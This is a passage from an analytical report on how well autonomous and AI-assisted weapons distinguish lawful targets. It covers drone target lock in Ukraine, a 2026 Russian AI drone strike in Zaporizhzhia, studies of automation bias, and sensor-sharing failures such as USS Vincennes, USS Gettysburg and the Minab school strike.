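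Trabucco and Heller reply that soldiers make these judgements badly too. They describe an incident in Afghanistan in which American soldiers fired on girls cutting grass, killing one and injuring four, all aged between six and seventeen. The soldiers inferred hostile intent from earlier attacks in the area and mistook the girls' sickles for guns. They also assumed the girls were men because the girls were using their headscarves to carry the grass instead of wearing them.

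A machine would not have been tired or afraid. Trabucco and Heller also cite experiments in which people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands, a bias a machine would not have. They go further and argue that a machine would not mistake people for fighters just because it expected to find the enemy there. This is doubtful, because classifiers learn expectations from their training data. The radar networks in the previous section could often identify a vehicle from the ground around it. A network trained on data in which most people in fields were fighters could similarly learn to treat a field as evidence that someone is a fighter. A machine, like a person, may also mistake a sickle for a gun at a distance.

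The human figures that Trabucco and Heller give are not error rates, so they can't be compared with a machine's. For example, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, or 77%. This is a share of losses, and it is high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few American vehicles. If they had destroyed another 270, the share would have been 9% with the same number of American mistakes.

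Trabucco and Heller also state that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. The figure presumably includes only casualties caused by American or allied forces, since insurgents caused most of the total. It too covers only the causes of known harm, so it does not show how often soldiers misidentified the people they saw. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that, when they wrote, nobody had systematically compared machines with soldiers. They propose that researchers list the tasks a rule requires, measure how well machines and soldiers perform them, and work out in which situations each does better.

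Their argument about self-preservation, which comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is more persuasive. A soldier who waits to find out whether an object is a rifle may be killed, whereas an unmanned weapon can wait without risking its users' lives. But a remotely piloted drone can wait too, so the fairest comparison for a flying autonomous weapon is with a pilot who watches the same video from a safe base, perhaps with software to help. That pilot can still be tired or expect to see enemies.

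Trabucco and Heller also suggest letting weapons attack only categories that are unquestionably lawful targets, which they think would essentially guarantee compliance with the principle of distinction. This restriction would prevent commanders from choosing an unlawful category, but not recognition errors. Patriot shot down a Tornado even though its target category, enemy missiles, was unquestionably lawful.

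The suggestion would work best against uniformed soldiers in a trench line with no civilians nearby. Most of a weapon's unlawful strikes there would hit soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender, so testing how well it recognised uniforms would not reveal the most important errors.

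## How much of the discrimination does the human operator do?

A person can take part in an attack in at least three ways. With target lock, the operator picks one object and the drone follows it. In an area search, the operator picks a place, a time and a target category, and the weapon picks the object. With approval, software proposes an object and a person decides whether to attack it. The machine can make different errors in each arrangement.

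| Arrangement | What the machine can get wrong | What the person can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target lock | Losing the object or switching to a neighbouring one | Picking the wrong object |
| Area search | Labelling a non-target as a target | Choosing an unlawful category, or a place with many look-alikes |
| Approval | Proposing non-targets and overlooking targets | Approving a wrong proposal |

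A single drone can combine them. For example, its software may point out a vehicle the operator had not noticed, then follow it once the operator selects it.

### Target lock in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units use target lock mainly because Russian jammers often cut the radio link before a drone arrives. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, called the function very useful in an August 2026 interview with Business Insider, relayed by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. He said all the systems then on the battlefield still involved a human to a large degree.

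The Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, is one of the better-documented examples. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses in the occupied village of Borysivka. A surveillance drone had spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved in, and jamming had stopped two ordinary attack drones. The Bumblebee's pilot focused its camera on one building, his navigator compared the image with a digital map, and the pilot then released the drone. It lost contact on the way down but kept flying and hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed any soldiers.

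In this attack, people alone distinguished the target from non-targets. They inferred from surveillance that soldiers were using the building, and that use made it a military objective. The software only had to keep tracking the building, and the weapon would have flown the same way if civilians had been sheltering there instead.

In a sales pamphlet obtained by The New York Times, the manufacturer claims more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025 and a direct-hit rate of over 70%. Pilots say they have flown thousands more missions since. The hit rate measures how often the drone reached the object its pilot had picked, not how often that object was a lawful target.

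The same applies to a broader estimate from CSIS, an American policy institute. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, because drones no longer depend on a steady link or a skilled pilot. But a Ukrainian captain who brings new technology into the brigade that flew the Borysivka mission told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Both can be true, since many pilots are not highly skilled and jamming can defeat even the best pilots.

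### How old is the operator's judgement?

Target lock works over growing distances. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes Underdog, a module that adds target lock to other manufacturers' drones, and had supplied more than 50,000 of the modules by the end of 2025. Early versions could take over for the last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the limit was 2,000 metres. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of a small attack drone, that increases the longest flight after the module takes over from 13 seconds to just over a minute.

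The operator judges the target before the drone reaches it, and the scene can change in the meantime. In a minute, a bus can pull up beside a parked military lorry, or the lorry's crew can get out and surrender. An operator with a working link can call off the attack, but the drone's ability to finish an attack on its own exists largely for cases where the link has been lost.

A longer range also makes it harder for the operator to see what the object is. Suppose the camera has a 30° field of view and an image 1,920 pixels wide. At 2,000 metres, each pixel covers about 56 centimetres, so a vehicle two metres high is fewer than four pixels tall. Under John Johnson's rule for human observers, the operator would need about eight pixels to recognise what kind of vehicle it is. That would take a better camera or, as at Borysivka, another drone that had already identified the target.

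The New York Times watched NORDA test its software on a black SUV driving along farm roads. Whatever the driver did, the drone closed in each time, and the test pilot took back control just before impact. The conditions were easy, with daylight, low speeds, an unbroken view and only one vehicle to follow. The test showed that the software could follow a turning car, but could not measure how often the lock would jump to another car in traffic. When the pilot turned the drone towards the van he was sitting in, the software briefly gave him the option of locking on to that too.

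Some drones with target lock also find targets for the operator. The Bumblebee's software draws green squares around soldiers, vehicles, bunkers and other drones on the video, often before the pilot has spotted them. The pilot still has to choose one, but a pilot who cannot make out what is inside the chosen square is accepting the software's identification, even though the mission will count as one in which a human chose the target.

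In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that one company had automated 95% of an interceptor drone's attack cycle. According to UNIAN, the operator selects the enemy drone and orders the attack, and the system does the rest. The operator's 5% of the cycle may therefore include most of the discrimination.

### When the weapon picks the object

In an area search, the operator contributes to discrimination by choosing the target category, place and time, and these choices can be enough. In its "Spiderweb" operation of June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from hidden lorries against Russian air bases. Ukraine says some drones lost contact, followed their planned routes using AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected their targets. Large military aircraft are a narrow category, and nearly all of those on a bomber base are military objectives, so the planners had excluded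 most possible wrong strikes before launch.

Place and time matter even more when the target category is broad. According to Tom's Hardware, Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defence-industry figure, has described a 2024 test in which ten drones hunted Russian soldiers with no link to their operators. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the contested town of Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed. If the account is right, the software did not have to tell soldiers from civilians, so any distinction between them depended on whether the planners knew that only enemy soldiers were in the area. Nothing in the account suggests that the drones could have recognised a surrender.

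It is often hard to find out whether a drone is using target lock or searching an area. Zhluktenko describes the Hornet, a Ukrainian-operated strike drone with a range of over 90 miles, as an example of target lock. But *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes weapons experts who told the BBC that Ukraine launches Hornets towards a rough target area and that AI then directs them to Russian military targets as the drones find them. The Hornet may have both modes, or the experts may have left out a step in which a person confirms the target. The difference matters on supply roads, where military and civilian lorries travel together.

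### The strike of 6 July 2026

The best-documented area search that killed civilians took place in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. On 6 July 2026, Russian forces sent a Molniya, a cheap drone that looks like a model aeroplane, to attack a petrol station. The drone, one of a group of about six, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The first reports, such as RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026), gave the toll as two dead and nine wounded.

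The main account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which is based on interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They concluded that human operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that its software would choose the exact target on arrival. The target was "most likely" propane tanks, which the developers had trained the software to recognise.

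The investigators relied on three kinds of physical evidence.

Drones recovered in the city contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software. Times reporters photographed the modules in two unexploded drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The drones had enough computing power to choose targets, but the same computer could also run target lock or compare the ground with stored pictures for navigation.

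The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that none of the six was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, but weaker evidence that they chose their own targets. As the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita points out, a drone that only follows a programmed route would not need an antenna either.

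The data on the module were not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say they found pictures of terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because a drone that flew only to fixed coordinates would not need a list of target types.

### What remains uncertain

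Nobody has published the code, and everyone known to have examined it works for or with one side in the war. The Times could verify the hardware independently but had to rely on the Ukrainian experts' account of what the software did.

It is also not certain that the evidence came from the fatal drone. Kramer writes that the readable chip was the one "in the Zaporizhzhia attack". But the two drones that the reporters saw were duds from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the computers came from other drones. It is reasonable to infer, though not established, that drones of the same type in the same campaign ran the same software.

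Complete code could show that the software was able to recognise propane tanks, but not whether it had found any before the drone hit the wall. The drone may have been diving at a tank it had correctly recognised, diving at something it had mistaken for one, or still searching. A saved video or a log of the classifier's scores could show which, if either survived the explosion.

Bondar's description of the strike as the first documented case of its kind is therefore conditional. If the findings are right, this is the first known time a Russian drone with such a system has killed civilians. The case is much stronger evidence that Russia is using weapons designed to choose their own targets than of how accurately those weapons choose.

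### Three separate faults

Several things went wrong in Zaporizhzhia, and better recognition would have fixed none of the three described here.

Most importantly, people chose the category. A propane tank is large, has a simple shape and seldom moves, so it should be easier to recognise than most military vehicles. But it is normally a civilian object, and nothing in its appearance shows whether an army uses the fuel. Even a perfect classifier would have led the drone to the tanks at a city petrol station. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as military recruitment centres. They do not know why it chose these targets for its tests.

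The choice of target doesn't seem to have had much to do with AI. 24 Kanal's *Ворог атакував Запоріжжя* lists attacks on petrol stations in Sumy, Izium and Kharkiv within about two days of the Zaporizhzhia strike. The Izium attack killed a 19-year-old attendant and reportedly used rocket artillery, which cannot recognise anything. A human pilot flying the Molniya would not have helped if the pilot had orders to hit petrol stations.

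The Insider reports that the drone also failed to get round a building near the station. That is a failure of navigation or obstacle avoidance, which can happen even with an excellent classifier. Fixing it might have saved these three people, but it would also have made the drone more likely to reach the propane tanks, where an explosion could have killed more. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the Russians to find and correct such errors.

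None of the published accounts mentions a function that would have called off the attack if people were nearby. The drone had no radio link, so an operator could not have called it off either. The software could have included such a function, since detecting people is a standard task for computers like the Jetson Orin. But a drone that turned away whenever it detected a person would rarely be able to attack a working petrol station. Users who wanted to strike one would have to disable or loosen that rule, so the risk to people nearby would still depend on the users' choice of target.

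Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have since put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to make them harder for the classifier to recognise. This may protect the tanks, but if the drone is programmed to pick the best match it can find, however poor, the sheets could send it to another object nearby.

### The V2U and other Russian systems

Russian drones reportedly choose their own targets outside Zaporizhzhia too. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that also uses Jetson Orin. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports, based on an earlier Cybernews article, that the computer enables both autonomous flight and target selection. Rzeczpospolita says that Russia has also tested the V2U around Zaporizhzhia.

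An analyst quoted by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media describes a narrower role for the V2U's computer, in which machine vision works as a seeker that guides the drone to its target in the last part of the flight. Target lock alone would be enough for this. Neither description comes with test results, and the hardware is consistent with both.

The Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov similarly says that the MS001, a modified version of the long-range Shahed drone, identifies targets on its own, according to Tom's Hardware. Again, the known evidence is mostly the drone's components. By contrast, the developers of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone, say that an operator chooses the target before the drone homes in on it, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group.

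Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons published in November 2026, explains why hardware might still offer a clue to whether the operator or the weapon picks the target. A computer as cheap as a Raspberry Pi can follow an object that someone has already chosen, while the more expensive Jetson modules can also detect and classify potential targets. A developer who only wanted target lock could therefore save money by leaving out the Jetson. The clue is weak, though, because the developer might also want a Jetson for better tracking.

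The study also argues that a 25% error rate would not matter much to Russia, because it could compensate by launching more drones. That may be true of the military effect, but the effect on civilians depends on what the drones hit instead of their targets. Errors that hit empty ground only waste money, but if a quarter of the drones hit civilian vehicles, an attack with 1,000 drones would hit 250 of them, and a larger attack would hit proportionally more.

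### Experiments on automation bias

Having a person approve the targets a machine selects seems to combine the machine's fast search with a human check on its mistakes. How well this works depends largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated the effect in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students in a simulated flight task had to watch gauges while doing other work. Some had a computer aid, usually right, that pointed out important events and recommended actions. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. The aid also sometimes recommended the wrong action, and students often followed it even though reliable gauges showed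 it was wrong.

The students were not professionals, but experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating for about 80% of images when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

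The radiologists' task is closer to approving targets, because they could see the image themselves and could have ignored the suggestion. The percentages won't carry over directly. The radiologists chose among several ratings, some of which differ only slightly, while a person approving a strike answers yes or no. The radiologists also weren't under enemy fire.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the study can't show how trained operators would behave, but it suggests that a brief introduction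 to AI could make an operator worse at catching its errors.

Speed probably adds to the problem. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN summarise Blanchard and Bruun's argument that AI produces more recommendations in less time, which leaves people less time to check each one. They also cite the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research's finding that human control depends on the interface, the operator's training, the task's difficulty and the time available, as well as on having a button to cancel the attack. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and one officer who reviewed Lavender's output spent about 20 seconds on each name.

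### When does approval add discrimination?

The effect of approval can be calculated from three numbers. Let *p* be the precision of the machine's proposals, *a* the share of correct proposals that the reviewer approves, and *w* the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer approves. The precision of the resulting strikes is:

*ap* / (*ap* + *w*(1 − *p*))

The reviewer raises precision only if *a* is greater than *w*. The table below applies this to invented reviewers in the invented tank example, where the software labels 19 tanks and an average of 9.8 civilian vehicles as targets.

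| Reviewer | Correct proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Tanks struck | Wrong strikes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 19 | 9.8 | 66% |
| Rejects half at random | 50% | 50% | 9.5 | 4.9 | 66% |
| Usually trusts the machine | 98% | 80% | 18.6 | 7.8 | 70% |
| Checks carefully | 90% | 20% | 17.1 | 2.0 | 90% |

The rejection rate alone is not enough to judge the review process. A reviewer can reject a large share of proposals and still add no discrimination. The random reviewer in the second row halves the number of wrong strikes, but only by halving the number of attacks. A reviewer who rejects very little may be doing a good job if nearly all the machine's proposals are correct.

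Careful review helps less when the category is hard to identify. In the invented fighter example, the software proposes 40 fighters and about 500 other people. The careful reviewer would approve 36 of the fighters and about 100 of the others, for a precision of 27%. At five minutes a case, reviewing the tank proposals would take less than two and a half hours, while reviewing the fighter proposals would take about 45 hours. Allowing 20 seconds a case would cut the 45 hours to three, but the reviewer would then be unlikely to reject 80% of the wrong proposals.

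More time doesn't help a human reviewer who sees only what the software saw. If a few of several identical white vans carry ammunition, for example, looking longer won't show which ones. The reviewer can improve discrimination by using other evidence, such as intercepted radio messages, a second camera angle, or the knowledge that a market opens on that road at eight. People are also better able than a classifier trained on vehicles to notice things it wasn't trained to recognise, such as a crowd around a correctly identified tank.

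An operator who only approves the software's proposals cannot recover targets that it never proposes. Missing a target reduces the attack's military effect but usually doesn't endanger civilians. Missing something can endanger civilians if the software also marks things to avoid, because a reviewer who relies on those marks may not look for an ambulance that the software has overlooked. The students in the flight task made the same kind of mistake when their aid gave no alert.

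The human's role also depends on whether the reviewer can withdraw an approval. The Blaze, an interceptor drone made by the Latvian company Origin Robotics, finds and follows its target by itself but needs a person to confirm the attack. UNIAN reports that it destroys itself if the link breaks. This prevents it from completing an attack that nobody can stop, but it also means that drones can be lost to jamming. By contrast, the founder of X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, told The New York Times that pilots can abort attacks on soldiers whom its software has selected, but that the drones could hunt alone if communications fail. It is unclear whether this has happened. In such a drone, enemy jamming could remove the human check without the operator having decided to give it up.

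An armed force could measure how much its reviewers add by mixing target proposals it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work, with strikes disabled, and counting how many of these they approve. The test proposals would need to be about as rare as real errors, since reviewers who expect many mistakes look harder for them. They should also include correctly recognised objects that are not lawful targets, such as a tank whose crew is surrendering. Otherwise the test would measure only how well reviewers correct the software's labels.

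## What do shared sensing platforms add, and how do they spread errors?

A human reviewer who has only the data the software used will miss many of its errors, so armed forces try to give both people and weapons more information. Shared sensing platforms do this by merging data from many sensors for everyone on the network. This can make identification much more accurate if the sensors' errors differ, but if the sensors share an error, the platform spreads it and makes it look better supported than it is.

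### From detections to a shared track

Most shared sensing platforms collect detections from radars, cameras, radio receivers and human observers. They work out which detections belong to the same object and join them into a track, a record of that object's movements. They then give the track a label, such as "friendly fighter" or "unknown", and send the labelled track to other units and sometimes to weapons.

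The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a well-documented example of the last step. CEC combines a ship's own sensor data with data from other units, and the ship's combat system can use the resulting track to engage a target, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

Maven Smart System, Palantir's decision-support system for the US military, handles more kinds of data. According to officials in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), it merges more than 150 inputs, and before the American attack on Iran in February 2026 it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. These accounts document its speed and importance, but the few public figures on its accuracy are old and don't include false alarm rates.

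Ukraine's Delta system shows reports from drones, satellites and human observers on a shared digital map. Ukrainian forces have relied on it for much of the war, which is strong evidence that its basic functions work but weaker evidence that objects on the map are labelled correctly.

Most public descriptions of Lattice come from its American maker, Anduril. The company says Lattice merges sensor data, classifies objects and lets one operator direct many machines. American agencies have bought systems that run on it, which supports the claim that it is useful but does not show how accurate it is. Palantir's claims need similar caution. Wood and colleagues note that journalists often seem to repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

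No public figures seem to exist for how often Maven, Delta or Lattice gives an object the wrong label.

### What a second sensor adds

The gain from a second sensor is easiest to calculate with odds. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a target, so the odds that a given vehicle is a target are 1 to 99. A sensor flags 80% of targets and 4% of non-targets. Its likelihood ratio, the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, is 20. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

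new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

After one flag, the odds are 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, the odds become 400 to 99, or about 80%. Independent means that a false alarm or a miss by one sensor doesn't make the same error by the other more likely.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. All the figures are invented.

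| Vehicles flagged by | Targets | Non-targets | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 80 | 396 | 17% |
| Two independent sensors | 64 | 16 | 80% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating 10% of the first's false alarms | 64 | 40 | 62% |
| Two sensors, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 64 | 198 | 24% |
| Two sensors, the second copying the first | 80 | 396 | 17% |

Even a small overlap in the sensors' errors lowers precision substantially. An independent second sensor would repeat 4% of the first one's false alarms by chance. If overlapping errors raise that share to 10%, precision falls from 80% to 62%. Requiring both sensors to agree also reduces detections, because each misses some targets that the other finds.

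The case in the last row is the most dangerous if the platform treats the copy as independent, because it will then display a probability of 80% when the true figure is still 17%. A commander who required 75% before attacking would hold fire after the first report and attack after the second, even though the second contained no new information.

### Why sensors repeat each other's errors

Two drones that carry the same classifier may make the same mistake about the same vehicle, especially if they see it from similar angles. If both used a network like Shaya's, whose training set had steep-angle images of only some vehicle types, a second drone overhead would probably repeat the first one's mistake. Adding a different kind of sensor helps more, if its training labels don't come from the same faulty source.

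A fresh satellite image can confirm that a building is still standing, but its listed purpose may come from a database entry written years ago. Five analysts who look up that entry are all relying on the same source. Similarly, when a unit receives a track from the network and reports it back as its own observation, a single observation can be counted twice.

A label stays with a shared track, so one mistake can affect every later decision about the object. In *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, Farrell (2022) considers an enemy and a civilian whose tracks cross. The software may then be unable to distinguish them, and Farrell argues that it should mark both tracks as ambiguous. If new evidence later shows that one is civilian, the software can deduce that the other is the enemy.

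This deduction saves time, but it assumes that the original identification was correct and that only two vehicles were involved. If the "enemy" label was wrong, or a third vehicle joined the other two, evidence that clears one civilian could lead to an attack on another.

Farrell also shows how combining sources can produce false certainty. Suppose one doctor thinks a patient has a 99% chance of migraine and a 1% chance of stroke, while another thinks the patient has a 99% chance of allergies and a 1% chance of stroke. Two standard methods of combining evidence give stroke a 100% chance, because it is the only diagnosis that neither doctor has ruled out. Farrell's method gives stroke a 0.01% chance and assigns the other 99.99% to something neither doctor considered.

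The absurd result depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero. If each had given the other's diagnosis 1% and their own 98%, the standard calculation would put the probability of a stroke at about 0.5%. Farrell's alternative can mislead too, since one doctor may be wrong. Two sensors that disagree this strongly may have detected an unknown object, or each may have detected a different object. Either way, users need to know about the conflict.

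### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The sensors had tracked the airliner correctly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed the airliner climbing steadily and sending only a civilian identification friend or foe (IFF) code. The F-14 label probably came from a different aircraft's IFF signal. An operator had selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas airport, which had both civilian and military traffic. His IFF equipment did not follow the track automatically, so it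 kept checking for signals near the airport and could have picked up one from a military aircraft on the ground.

After the F-14 report, another crew member repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending. Investigators thought stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, or that he might have confused range with altitude.

The captain, Will Rogers, had another explanation, which *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) supports. Vincennes first numbered the airliner's track 4474, while a nearby frigate, USS Sides, reported it as 4131. Aegis merged the two tracks and kept 4131 without alerting the operators. Another ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft far to the south-east. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and read out the data for the A-6, which was descending.

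*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an official Navy history, presents this account as fact, but it remains disputed. The official investigators found that no such track mix-up occurred on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. This doesn't rule out Rogers's version, in which the reused number was 4474.

The investigators' timeline offers some support for this account. About two minutes before the launch, an operator at one console selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft on that track was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the approaching aircraft's speed as 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner's recorded speed never exceeded 385. However, the recordings don't show what the operator told the captain, and the account comes from the officer who decided to fire.

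Information that could have corrected the error did not spread either. Cox writes that David Carlson, the commander of Sides, judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

The sensing therefore worked, but the sharing failed, even if Rogers's account is wrong. An IFF reply was attached to the wrong aircraft, and Carlson's assessment never reached Vincennes. The decision-making also failed, because an officer passed on the reports of a descent without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data, but they judged that he had acted prudently on what his crew told him.

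Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the F-14 label was not decisive, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the ship's broad default category already endangered airliners, and removing the false label would not have been enough without positive evidence that the aircraft was civilian.

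### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had Aegis, CEC and Link 16, a radio network on which ships and aircraft share positions and identities. In December 2024, its crew still mistook an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. Both of the jet's aviators ejected. A second missile from the cruiser narrowly missed another F/A-18.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the Navy's investigation, which found that Link 16 had repeatedly failed in the days and hours before the incident. The IFF system had several faults, including showing out-of-date information and failing to match IFF replies to CEC tracks, and the crew on duty did not know it wasn't working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft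 overhead was having problems with its own radar.

The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Seck, and the network showed the two jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly". How strongly a missing friendly label suggests an enemy depends on how reliably IFF is working. If friendly aircraft fail to reply only 1% of the time and enemy missiles never reply, a missing reply multiplies the odds of an enemy missile by 100, but if half of friendly replies get lost, it only doubles those odds. A crew that wrongly believes its IFF is working will therefore treat a missing reply as much stronger evidence of an enemy missile than it is.

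Other people on the network noticed signs of the mistake. Seck reports that the strike group's legal adviser saw friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, and that someone then radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The sensing, the sharing and the decision all failed. Investigators put much of the blame on the captain, saying his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. They also criticised the crew and the wider strike group, noting that Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, mentions training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" but omits the faulty equipment. That omission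 matters because, as TWZ reports, the Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident.

Testing of the network may also have fallen behind. DOT&E reported that the Navy's testers had run no operational test of CEC on Aegis-equipped ships in the year under review and expected to complete one in fiscal year 2026. It is unknown whether such a test would have revealed the faults on Gettysburg.

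### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school site was listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility on the American target list. The missiles hit the site people had chosen, so the main error was in what planners believed about it.

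Press reports based on unnamed officials give several causes, the first of which is outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, but satellite images showed a fence between the two by 2016, and play markings and a football pitch by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 images, unless the officials' images were older than reported or less detailed.

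The second reported cause is that commanders ignored warnings. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a CNN report that targeting systems had flagged some Iranian records as outdated, and that senior commanders approved some of the flagged targets anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for speed, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

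The third is over-reliance on AI. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Such assumptions were more dangerous because American forces had to move quickly, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no member of such a team reviewed the site. Officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

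A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The public facts are consistent with this, because the wrong classification was already in the database and no report shows that Maven misidentified the school in an image. But software can work as designed and still contribute to a wrong strike by quickly passing an old error to people who think it has already been checked. A person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times that Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, and that the function has already found some.

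The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March, and lawmakers demanded the results in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released its report. Until it does, it will be hard to judge how much each cause contributed.

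The available evidence suggests that the sensing worked, since satellites had photographed the school and an analyst had noticed the changes. The sharing failed because the analyst's note did not reach the database that planners used. If CNN's sources are right, decision-making also failed, because the commanders knew some of their records were out of date.

### Does a shared picture make broad categories safer?

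A shared picture helps most when a category depends on facts that no single camera can observe. In the earlier example of 100 identical white vans, three of which carry ammunition, suppose a camera watches the ammunition depot and flags 90% of the vans that load there, along with 1% of the others. If the network follows the flagged vans from the depot, its precision will be about 74% instead of 3%.

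That gain lasts only as long as the tracks remain correct. If one track in five has jumped to a different van by the time of the attack, precision falls to about 60%. Farrell's software is designed to record such ambiguities, and it can join a new track to an earlier one to preserve information about where the object came from. But a wrong join would transfer one van's history to another, making the second van look suspicious because of a place it had never been.

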